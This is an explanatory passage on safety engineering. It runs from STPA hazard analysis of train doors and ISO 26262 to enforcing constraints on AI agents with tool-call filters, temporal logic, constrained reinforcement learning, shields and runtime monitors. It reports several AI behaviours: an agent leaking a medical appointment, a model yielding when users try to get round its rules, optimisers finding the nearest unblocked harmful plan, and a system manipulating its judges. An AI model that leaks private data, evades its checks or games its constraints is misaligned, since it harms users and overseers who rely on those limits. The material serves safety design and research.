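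| 1 | No | Yes | No | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | No | No | No | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Safe | Hazardous (H-3) |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Safe | Hazardous (H-3) |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hazardous (H-2) | Hazardous (H-3) |
| 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Hazardous (H-2) | Hazardous (H-3) |

(A moving train is at a platform when it is pulling in or out.) The table yields four constraints on the door controller:

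- It must not open the doors while the train is moving (contexts 5 to 8).
- It must not open the doors while the train is stopped away from a platform, unless there is an emergency (context 2).
- It must open the doors when the train is stopped and there is an emergency (contexts 3 and 4).
- It must open the doors when the train is moving and there is an emergency (contexts 7 and 8).

The last constraint contradicts the first. If a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, and keeping them shut traps people with the fire. Reprogramming the door controller can't solve this, because the controller can only give the command to open the doors or withhold it.

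Thomas therefore looks for a solution in the rest of the train. Passengers move to other cars while the brakes stop the train, and then the doors open. The door controller keeps the doors shut while the train is moving, which removes the fourth constraint. The brake controller gets a new constraint that it must stop the train in an emergency. That constraint would need its own context table, since stopping at once might be worse than continuing if the train is in a long tunnel.

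Analysts discover the conflict only if they fill in both columns correctly. In one of the thesis's tables, Thomas marks withholding the command as safe whenever the train is moving, even in an emergency. That table therefore doesn't show the conflict, although a note elsewhere in the thesis mentions it. A later table, in Thomas's slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, marks withholding the command as hazardous when the train is moving in an emergency, which is correct under H-3 because people can't get out.

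### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts write two kinds of loss scenarios to work out how the hazards could still arise. In one, the controller gives an unsafe command or withholds a necessary one. In the other, it gives the right command but the equipment doesn't carry it out properly.

Leveson and Thomas list four reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command: it breaks down, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. On the wet leaves, the process model was wrong because the feedback was misleading. That scenario leads to a new requirement that the door controller receive a speed signal that doesn't depend on the wheels.

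Thomas considers a scenario in which there is an emergency but the door controller receives no signal. The detector may have stopped working after years without a fire, so staff must test it regularly and replace it on a schedule. Gases from the train's batteries might overwhelm it, so it must work when they are present. Or it might be the wrong type of detector for the emergency, so the designers should add other types and an emergency lever that passengers can pull.

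If the controller does give the command, the doors may still not open. A fire could disable the door motor, so the engineers must design and position the motor to withstand fire. The doors could also jam after closing on an object, so they must be able to close on one without jamming.

Scenarios can also turn a deadline for the whole system into deadlines for its parts. Suppose people must be able to leave within 10 seconds of the train stopping, and the doors take 4 seconds to open. The speed sensor and the controller then share the remaining 6 seconds. If the controller filters the speed signal for 8 seconds to be sure the train has stopped, it will break the constraint even though the filter works as designed.

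Some errors in the process model are more dangerous than others. If the controller wrongly registers the train as being at a platform, it may open the doors over the track, while the opposite error only makes passengers at an ordinary stop wait. Thomas therefore suggests that the controller treat a missing or corrupt platform signal as "not at a platform".

If the speed signal is missing, treating the train as stopped could open the doors while it is moving, but treating it as moving could trap people in a fire, so the engineers would need a second source of information or a manual release.

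Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing scenarios with a list of single causes such as "speed sensor fails". This would reduce the analysis to FMEA, in which analysts can miss dangerous combinations of causes. To cover sabotage, analysts also consider how an attacker could cause each scenario, for example by faking the speed signal.

### Generating requirements from the tables

Context tables have a fixed structure, so a program can do part of the analysis. Thomas represents an unsafe control action as four items: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. A program generates every combination from lists of controllers, commands, variables and values. Engineers then mark the hazardous ones. This step usually can't be automated early in a project because nobody yet has a complete model of how the system behaves.

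Once the table is complete, the program derives the requirements. For a given controller and command, let $G(c)$ mean that giving the command in context $c$ is hazardous, $W(c)$ that withholding it is hazardous, and $R(c)$ that the controller is required to give it. The requirements must satisfy two conditions in every context:

$$G(c) \Rightarrow \neg R(c) \qquad\qquad W(c) \Rightarrow R(c)$$

If $G(c)$ and $W(c)$ are both true in some context, no $R$ can satisfy both conditions, so the program reports a conflict. For the train doors, let $m$ mean that the train is moving, $p$ that it is at a platform, and $e$ that there is an emergency. The table above then reduces to:

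$$G = m \vee (\neg p \wedge \neg e) \qquad\qquad W = e \qquad\qquad G \wedge W = m \wedge e$$

The last expression describes the conflict, which occurs when the train is moving during an emergency. After the design change, engineers accept that the doors stay shut until the train stops, so $W$ becomes $\neg m \wedge e$. The two conditions now determine what the controller must do in seven of the eight contexts.

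The exception is context 1, an ordinary stop at a platform. None of the three hazards arises if the doors stay shut there, so a train that never lets anyone off at a station would satisfy the safety requirements. Thomas therefore adds a condition for the system's function, which requires the doors to open in context 1. The complete rule is:

$$R = \neg m \wedge (p \vee e)$$

The controller opens the doors if the train has stopped and is either at a platform or in an emergency. The program can also report any context in which the train's function requires a command that would cause a hazard.

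Thomas also applied the method to a valve in a nuclear power plant, on the pipe that carries steam from a steam generator to the turbine. Closing the valve isolates the steam generator after a leak but also cuts off a route for cooling the reactor. The table has four variables, three for different leaks and one for whether backup cooling is adequate, which makes 16 contexts. Seven of them combine a leak with inadequate backup cooling, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

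Consultations with nuclear engineers and regulators suggested that earlier safety analyses of the valve's control may not have covered these seven contexts. Existing controllers did not account for the state of the backup systems and could close the valve automatically after any rupture. For the study, Thomas assumed it was better to leave the valve open in one of the seven contexts and close it in the other six, but said experts should check this assumption before anyone relied on it.

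### What the tables make exhaustive

The procedure covers every combination of the listed controllers, commands, variables and values, but it doesn't ensure that the lists include everything relevant. Thomas calls the method "not infallible" because it depends on the analyst to find the variables.

The three-variable table, for example, doesn't include whether someone is stuck in the doorway. Adding this variable doubles the number of contexts to 16 and changes some of the answers. Withholding "open doors" was safe in context 1, but it is hazardous if the doors have just closed on a passenger. In context 2, away from a platform, a person in the doorway creates another conflict, because opening the doors could let the person fall out and keeping them shut leaves the person trapped. The thesis assumes that the doors should stay shut while a crew member comes to help. Under the rule in Thomas's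 slides, the doors would open, although a table in the same slides marks this as hazardous.

Even 16 contexts leave out some dangers on real railways. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis that applies STPA to the planned automation of Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, describes a passenger who goes undetected between the train doors and the platform doors at departure. A table could record that nobody is in the doorway and still miss this person. Trains also have doors on both sides, and opening them on the side away from the platform would count as safe in context 1, because the command "open doors" doesn't specify a side. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check for a wrong direction when a command includes a direction, but this only helps if the analyst has included the side in the command.

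Adding variables quickly makes the table too long to fill in by hand. A more detailed version of the door example replaces the abstract variables with ten sensor readings, which have 1,024 combinations if each reading has two values. Thomas instead has engineers fill in a small table of abstract variables and write rules for inferring those variables from the sensors. A program then generates the large table.

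A mistake in one of these rules can affect many rows. In some rows of the detailed door table, smoke and toxic gas are on board, two speed sensors read "stopped" and a third reads "moving". The table treats the train as moving and marks it safe to withhold the "open doors" command. If the third sensor is faulty, the train is stopped and people are trapped in the smoke.

### Fitting STPA to ISO 26262

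STPA doesn't estimate the likelihood of a hazard or determine how strictly engineers must guard against it. ISO 26262 has its integrity levels, the ASILs, for this purpose, but it lacks a systematic way to define the item under analysis, according to Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*. They combine the two methods as follows:

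1. Engineers use STPA to identify losses, hazards and constraints and to draw the control structure, which shows them the item's boundary and its connections to other equipment.
2. They combine the hazards with driving situations, rate the resulting events for severity, exposure and controllability, and write a safety goal for each, as ISO 26262 requires.
3. They return to STPA and use those events and situations to find unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The situations also suggest variables for the process model, such as whether the vehicle is on a motorway, in a car park or at a junction.
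4. They turn the resulting constraints into functional safety requirements.

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues tried this on a fully automated vehicle being developed by the car-parts company Continental. They identified 24 types of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. One hazard was that the vehicle loses steering control because it receives a wrong torque value. For motorway driving, they rated this hazard S3 for severity, E3 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL C. They rated every event C3 because nobody on board is expected to take over.

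They then identified an unsafe control action that could lead to this hazard: the driving software does not send a valid trajectory to the motion controller while the vehicle is going too fast on a motorway. In one scenario, poor communication with a remote server causes this. From that scenario they derived the constraint that the software shall receive correct data from the server without delay. No radio link can guarantee that, so the engineers would also need to specify what the vehicle does when data are late or wrong.

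The 176 hazards are far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommended a year later. Many describe causes inside the vehicle, such as "receives wrong environmental model data". An analyst following the *Handbook* would put these in the loss scenarios rather than count them as hazards.

A harder problem is that a hazard must involve a malfunction in ISO 26262 but not in STPA. If a driverless shuttle's item definition specifies that the doors open when the wheels stop turning, they could open while the shuttle is sliding on ice. Analysts using STPA would count this as a hazard, but engineers couldn't assign it an ASIL under ISO 26262, because the shuttle behaved as intended.

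Abdulkhaleq and colleagues conclude that STPA can extend the scope of ISO 26262, but that engineers would have to change the assumptions and terms of both methods before transferring results directly. Their study used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and predates ISO 21448, which now covers hazards like the shuttle's.

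## How does a safety constraint become a limit on an AI agent?

Suppose an analyst has derived the constraint that private data must not reach anyone without a right to see it. To make an AI agent obey it, engineers have to rewrite it as a formal rule and supply the information a program needs to evaluate that rule. Then they either train the agent to respect the rule or have a separate program check the agent's actions. The constraint can lose part of its meaning at each stage.

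### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) follows one example through most of the process. An agent built on a language model resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work.

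Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to this agent. They list the stakeholders and what each of them values, then invert the values to get losses. They look for behaviour that could cause each loss, write requirements in plain language, and refine these into specifications that a program can check:

| Stage | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | Other people attending the event |
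| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails include only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user explicitly authorises it | After changing an event, the agent promptly notifies all the other attendees |
| Specification | Event details are private to anyone not attending, and no email may include data private to its recipient | One email to each attendee directly follows every change to an event |

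The privacy specification limits where information may flow, and the notification specification limits the order of tool calls. Both replace vague words with exact conditions. A program can't determine which details are "essential", but it can check whether Bob is attending the medical appointment. Since he isn't, the program can treat every detail of the appointment as private from him, without having to identify the treatment as a sensitive subject. A second language model screening the emails would have to infer that sensitivity from the appointment's title, and might fail.

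The privacy specification also doesn't cover every way the loss could happen, because it checks only the email tool. If the agent wrote "moved because of a clinic visit" in the description of the work meeting, Bob could read it in a shared calendar. Engineers would have to extend the rule to every tool whose output other people can see.

### Labels, tools and symbols

To evaluate the specifications, a program needs a symbol for each concept in them, such as "this email contains data private to its recipient", and labels that show when each symbol applies. Agents usually connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. When Doshi and colleagues wrote their paper, the protocol offered only a few optional labels and advised treating tools as untrusted. They propose requiring labels for what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether anyone has verified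 its output. A program could then stop data marked "private" from entering any tool marked as writing to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

These labels are only useful if they are true. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but a tool from an open market could be mislabeled. Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or certifying the labels.

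Labels are harder to track once data have entered the model. Under the privacy specification, information derived from private data is at least as private as its source. A language model typically receives the results of all its tools in one long text, and any part of that text can influence what it writes next. The new time of Bob's meeting depends on the medical appointment, so on a strict reading even "the meeting is now at 3 pm" derives from private data, and the agent couldn't send it. A looser rule might drop the label when the appointment seems not to have influenced the email, but that would rely on a guess about the model's reasoning. One way to avoid this problem is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

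Each rule also needs a place in the software where a program applies it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while validation errors are unresolved. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to an enforcement point in the tool's code.

### Four kinds of enforcement rule

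Doshi and colleagues sort the rules for their agent into four kinds:

- A blocklist rule refuses an action outright, such as putting private data into an email.
- A mustlist rule requires an action, such as emailing each attendee after a change.
- An allowlist rule lets a safe action proceed without asking the user, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- A confirmation rule asks the user about ambiguous or high-stakes actions, such as including private information on purpose.

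A program outside the agent would apply these rules to each tool call, so that a mistaken or manipulated model couldn't skip them. The agent should rarely ask for confirmation, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

Rules can contradict each other, as the constraints on the train doors did. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious blocklist rule that forbids all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, and the mustlist rule requires an email after every change. An agent under both rules could not move a meeting without breaking one of them. Hiding the unrelated events would avoid the contradiction by letting the agent send its emails.

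### What the Alloy check established

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model represents the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. They define a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, for a leak.

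Without rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email, but with the rules in place it found none. It also found that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, which matters because rules that blocked everything would also have prevented every leak.

The check shows that the rules are sufficient within the model. It doesn't cover longer sequences, and it assumes the labels are correct. It also treats the user's confirmation as a safeguard, so a leak that a distracted user approved would not count as a leak. The check didn't involve a real agent, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls. They planned to measure later how many risky interactions it catches and how often it bothers the user.

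### Checking tool calls as the agent runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a program called Agent-C that enforces rules on customer-service agents. One rule is that an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of the agent's tool calls. When the language model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate a different one.

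The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, followed the retail rules in 93% of ordinary tasks but in only 4 of 17 tasks where the user was trying to get round them. With Agent-C, it followed them every time. It also completed slightly more of the ordinary retail tasks within the rules, 80% compared with 77%. Even with Agent-C, it completed only 44% of ordinary airline tasks within the rules.

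Agent-C achieves perfect compliance because it never lets a forbidden call through. This is an advantage over using another language model as a judge, which achieved 77% compliance on the retail tasks with a smaller agent model. But the guarantee covers only written rules, and it assumes that no other process changes the data between the check and the call. In a shared calendar, for example, a colleague could remove an attendee in between.

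Agent-C is also better at preventing actions than at making them happen. If the model stops before making a required call, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. For the calendar agent, the error would record that nobody had told Bob about the new time, but Bob still wouldn't know. It would be safer to have ordinary code send a standard email after every change.

### How a correct requirement becomes a wrong formula

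Engineers often write rules about sequences of actions in linear temporal logic. In this notation, $G$ means "at every step", $X$ means "at the next step" and $F$ means "at this step or some later one". Let $p$ mean that the agent sends an email containing private data, and $a$ that the user has authorised it. The privacy requirement becomes $G(p \to a)$: at every step, if the email contains private data, the user has authorised it. It's easy to write $G(a \to p)$ by mistake, which has a very different effect:

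| Private data in the email? | Authorised? | Correct rule, $p \to a$ | Reversed rule, $a \to p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | Violated |
| Yes | No | Violated | Satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The email to Bob is in the third row. The reversed rule allows it, and blocks a harmless email if the user authorised a disclosure that the agent didn't make.

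Language models make similar mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, both since superseded. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula stated that override is permitted when neither condition applies. It did not forbid override when one of them did apply, so it remained true even if the system allowed override then. Of the 450 formulas, 23 could be true while the system violated the requirement, and 32 left out part of the requirement.

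Human experts make mistakes too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into temporal logic. The students got 47% of their answers wrong, and researchers who had used the logic before got 28% wrong. The most common error was a missing $G$. Without it, the privacy rule is $p \to a$, which applies only to the first step of the run, so the agent could leak anything from the second step on.

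The notification requirement is also easy to get wrong. Let $u$ mean that the agent changes an event and $e$ that it emails the only other attendee. The formula $G(u \to F e)$ requires an email at some point, so an email a year later would satisfy it. The specification is closer to $G(u \to X e)$, which requires the email at the next step. But with three attendees, the agent can send only one of the emails at the next step, so the formula has to allow for a sequence of emails.

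A good set of predefined symbols seems to help a model write rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules for Agent-C from the retail policy, in a language that already included terms for the tools and their data. An agent using these rules complied and completed tasks exactly as often as one using the hand-written rules, though Claude tended to add unnecessary checks.

Errors in formal constraints can survive into published work. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions and collide with an obstacle in at most 10%. The printed formulas swap state 2 (collision) and state 3 (arrival), so they require a collision with a probability of at least 0.6 and arrival with a probability of at most 0.1. Anyone who copied them would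 pass a vehicle that crashed on most missions and rarely arrived. The reported results fit the intended formulas, so the swap is probably a slip in the text.

The same study has another, less obvious discrepancy. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, because a hazard study found that longer exposure could damage its cargo. The researchers tested this limit by averaging over missions and got about 16 timesteps, but the vehicle could still have spent far more than 20 in many of those missions.

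### Penalties, budgets and shields

The delivery vehicle learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns more reward. Engineers can impose a safety constraint on such a policy in three main ways.

The simplest way to turn a safety constraint into a limit on an agent is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each violation. Imrie and colleagues intended a penalty of 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone, although a sign error in the printed version turns both into bonuses. The intended penalties make one collision as bad as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone. The reward does not include the actual limits, which were 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and collisions in 10% of missions, so the team could only train the vehicle and then test whether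 it met them. In 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, too close to the required 60% to be sure that it meets the requirement. When it started near the obstacle, it averaged 23 timesteps in unsafe zones, exceeding the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements. Finding a suitable penalty can take many training runs. In one of their examples, it took seven runs to find a penalty that removed the required half of a neural network's connections. They also point out that someone can relax a safety requirement by lowering its penalty, and the change will look like routine tuning.

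A constrained Markov decision process states the limit explicitly. The agent must find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $c_t$ is the cost, for example 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. Training methods for this problem usually raise the penalty automatically while the cost is above $d$ and lower it when the cost is below $d$.

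A limit of $d = 0.01$ violations per episode, where an episode is one complete task, permits about $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ violations over 10,000 episodes. These don't have to be spread evenly. If 1% of calendar conflicts involve a medical appointment, an agent that leaks every one of those appointments and nothing else meets the limit exactly. Setting $d = 0$ would allow no violations, but training can't confirm that an agent meets that limit. By the statistical rule used earlier for test cars, 10,000 episodes without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

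Averages can hide even more unsafe behaviour if very safe behaviour counts as a negative cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that, under an expected-cost constraint, about a third of a language model's responses were still unsafe near the end of training. Very safe responses had offset the unsafe ones in the average. Counting every safe response as zero prevents this offsetting, and with that change only a few responses per batch remained unsafe.

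A shield, or filter, blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Agent-C, for example, filters tool calls. Blocking is enough there because the forbidden event is itself an action, such as sending an email that leaks data. A vehicle's shield has to act earlier, because by the time a collision is one step away it may be too late to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) explains that a shield for continuous control needs a region of safe states and a policy that keeps the agent inside it. To work these out, engineers have to know how actions change the state of the world.

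They often don't know this exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the relevant probabilities from samples and calculates a range for each. The shield then uses the worst values within those ranges. It gives the agent a risk budget and permits only choices that stay within it. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.01, and one action has a worst-case violation probability of 0.03 while another has none. The shield lets the agent choose the risky action at most one time in three. This gives a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, the probability of a violation is at most 1%". The guarantee covers training as well as use, but a 1% limit per episode would again permit about 100 violations in 10,000 episodes.

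An example adapted from *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) shows how the three approaches differ. One action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has zero reward and zero cost, and the cost limit is $d = 0.5$. If the penalty per unit of cost is below 1, the agent always takes the first action, and if it is above 1, the agent never does. The best policy in the constrained process takes the first action half the time. A strict shield always blocks it, which is right if the cost represents a death but wasteful if it represents a little extra fuel.

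| Method | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A signal for each violation during training, and a weight | No limit on violations |
| Constrained decision process | The same signal, and a limit $d$ | An average cost of at most $d$ if training finds a true solution, but no limit for a single episode or during training |
| Shield or filter | Knowledge of how actions lead to violations, or reliable labels if the violation is itself an action | No violations, or a probability below a stated limit, provided that this knowledge is correct |

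Some newer methods fall between these categories. *ProSh* describes a shield that needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it has learned to predict penalties for unsafe behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a way to train language models to meet a limit on expected harm with a stated probability, though the limit still applies to an average over responses.

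### Monitoring a component that fails silently

Engineers can also monitor a component and switch to a safer mode when it breaks a rule. This is useful for perception models, whose errors are wrong descriptions of the world rather than actions that a filter could block. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, derive such monitors from safety goals of the kind used in ISO 26262. In their example, the model must detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. They write this rule as a formula in a temporal logic that can express exact times and quantities, then generate the monitor's code from the formula. If the model breaks the rule, the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a simpler backup system.

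They tested the monitor in a driving simulator with an older detection model. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the model broke the requirement 31 times without any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare hid a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because someone it had been tracking had suddenly disappeared.

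In the two cases that the monitor missed, the model had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor was working correctly, but no rule covered this mistake. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that if an object is truly a pedestrian, the model must not label it a statue. Engineers can check this rule in a simulator, which has a record of what every object truly is. A car on a real road has no such record, so its monitor would need another source of information, such as lidar, to tell a person from a statue, and that source could be wrong too.

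## Are safety constraints easier to write than a complete objective?

A filter or shield can only enforce constraints that somebody has written. Engineers favour constraints partly because they expect them to be easier to write than a complete objective, and the first draft usually is. A short list of prohibitions can cover a very large number of bad outcomes, and people who disagree about what an AI system should achieve can often agree on the list. But someone has to interpret the prohibitions and settle conflicts between them, and a capable system may still find a harmful plan that none of them forbids.

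### Four reasons to expect less work

The case for writing safety constraints instead of a complete objective has four premises: there are fewer unacceptable outcomes than desirable ones, people agree more readily on which outcomes are unacceptable, reviewers can check each constraint separately, and forgetting one constraint leaves the others in force.

There are far more ways to ruin a calendar than to keep it in order, but a short description can cover all the ways of ruining it. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a program that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this with a complete objective, a designer would have to state how much each file is worth compared with free space, speed and everything else the program could affect. Weld and Etzioni instead write one constraint,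 that the program must not bring about a state in which a file neither exists on the disk nor has a copy on tape. This also saves computation, because a program with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches its goal without breaking any, while a program with a complete objective may have to compare every plan to find the best.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, rely on countries agreeing on a core of negative rights. These rights protect people from interference, and include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They expect countries to agree even if their reasons are religious in one place and political in another, and they cite a review of 84 lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. Positive rights, such as a right to education, oblige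 someone to provide something, and they see no reason why every AI system should have to.

Countries that agree on a right to privacy may still disagree about what violates it. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore count behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that it does. An AI system would learn to predict those judgments. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments. The list of rights can stay short because courts work out most of the details case by case.

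People also disagree about how much risk is too much. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, had 299 online workers play a driving game and then judge whether certain moves were safe for the car. At most 5% thought it was safe to drive into a roadblock. Between 38% and 46%, depending on the version of the experiment, said it was safe to cross patches of ice when the move had a 1.2% chance of ending in a crash. Some may have misjudged the odds, which they had to work out from the map. But even if everyone agrees on the constraint "do not crash the car", it doesn't settle whether a 1.2% chance of crashing is acceptable.

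Separate review works well when a violation shows up in a single action or a single run. A cleaning robot and a delivery robot can share a constraint against injuring people, so a regulator can require it of both without approving either robot's purpose. Koopman and Widen describe constraints that nobody can check this way. They imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If pedestrians made up 20 of every 100 deaths before, they would make up 40 of every 50 afterwards, and nobody could detect this change from a single journey.

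Engineers who define safety as the lowest possible net risk would have to call that system an improvement. Koopman and Widen instead define a system as acceptably safe if it meets all its safety constraints. By "safety constraint" they mean any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system, which is a broader meaning than in the *STPA Handbook*. One constraint might cap total deaths, another might cap pedestrian deaths, and a third might require the car to obey traffic law even where breaking it would reduce collisions. Under this definition, nobody has to decide how many drivers' lives are worth one pedestrian's, as they would when writing a complete objective. But engineers do have to identify everyone the system might affect and find out what they will not accept, which makes the list of constraints longer.

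Forgetting a hazard doesn't undo the safety constraints that designers did write, but it leaves the system as exposed to that hazard as an incomplete objective would. If the designers of an air traffic system forget about noise, the separation constraint still keeps the aircraft apart. An objective that omits noise gives it no weight, so the system will accept any amount of noise for the smallest gain in something else. A system with a goal and a list of constraints that omits noise will do the same, and the constraints may even push it toward more noise.

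### The nearest unblocked strategy

A system that pursues a goal within constraints looks for the best plan the constraints allow. If the designers forbid the best plan because it is harmful, the next best may be almost the same. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem and credit it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

One example is a program that recommends links and tries to maximise clicks. It steers users towards conspiracy theories because believers are easier to predict. Suppose this plan earns 100 points, and the designers respond by banning every video labelled as a conspiracy theory. If videos that merely hint at the same theories earn 97 points and honest recommendations earn 80, the program will switch to the hints. The designers would have to anticipate and ban every harmful plan that earns more than 80 points, because the program needs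 to find only one they missed.

The constraint on deleting files has a similar gap. A program could erase the contents of each file without deleting the file itself, which would satisfy the constraint but destroy the data. Weld and Etzioni's program might never find this plan, because it accepts any plan that meets its goal. A program that searched for the plan that frees the most space would probably find it.

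The objection also holds that side effects are too numerous to list. Weld and Etzioni describe a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They suggest a general instruction to restore certain conditions once the job is done, rather than a separate rule against each kind of mess. This shortens the list, but someone still has to name the conditions, and some changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, can't be undone. Weld and Etzioni also consider telling the agent to use as little of each valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may require comparing every plan, which constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

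Bajgar and Horenovsky offer two remedies. Designers can state general principles such as freedom of thought, since videos that hint at a conspiracy theory interfere with it as much as videos that spell it out. They can also make respect for rights part of the system's training objective, so that it isn't constantly working against a filter. Both remedies require the system to understand what a constraint is for. They also create a new problem, because a system trained to satisfy a court could do so by manipulating the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard this as one of the main open problems with their proposal.

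### Making catastrophe harder without a perfect list

Defenders of constraints reply that the list doesn't have to be perfect. Each new constraint can make a catastrophic plan slower, riskier or less rewarding, and designers can stop once every such plan is worse for the system than doing the job properly. Some constraints achieve this without naming any harmful plan. For example, a factory program might get credit for at most 1,000 parts and have a fixed budget and a Friday deadline. It would gain nothing by taking over a second factory and would have little time to try.

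An invented example shows where this reply is strong and where it is weak. Suppose a system has 1,000 harmful plans available, and each of five constraints independently blocks 60% of them. About ten remain:

$$1000 \times 0.4^5 \approx 10$$

If the system finds harmful plans only by accident, the constraints have cut the risk by about 99%. If it searches thoroughly and gains from causing harm, the ten remaining plans may be as useful to it as the original thousand. If all five constraints use the same faulty classifier to recognise harm, they may all block the same 600 plans and leave 400.

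Bajgar and Horenovsky calculate how large a penalty would deter a system from violating a right. If its task can earn at most $R_{\max}$ and the designers will tolerate a probability of violation of at most $p$, the penalty should be

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{p}$$

They describe $p$ as the probability that the system respects the right, but the formula works only if $p$ is the highest tolerable risk. With a maximum reward of 100 and a tolerable risk of 0.001, the penalty for a violation is 100,000. A plan with a 0.2% chance of violation then has an expected penalty of 200, twice the maximum reward.

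This calculation needs a maximum reward, and some tasks don't have a natural one. Designers can impose a cap by compressing the scale, but this changes how the system handles risk. In Bajgar and Horenovsky's example, a system has to maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants. The designers score 100 descendants as 90 points and 1,000 as 99. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100. The system will choose the 50% chance of 100, because 50% of 90 is 45 and 25% of 99 is about 25.

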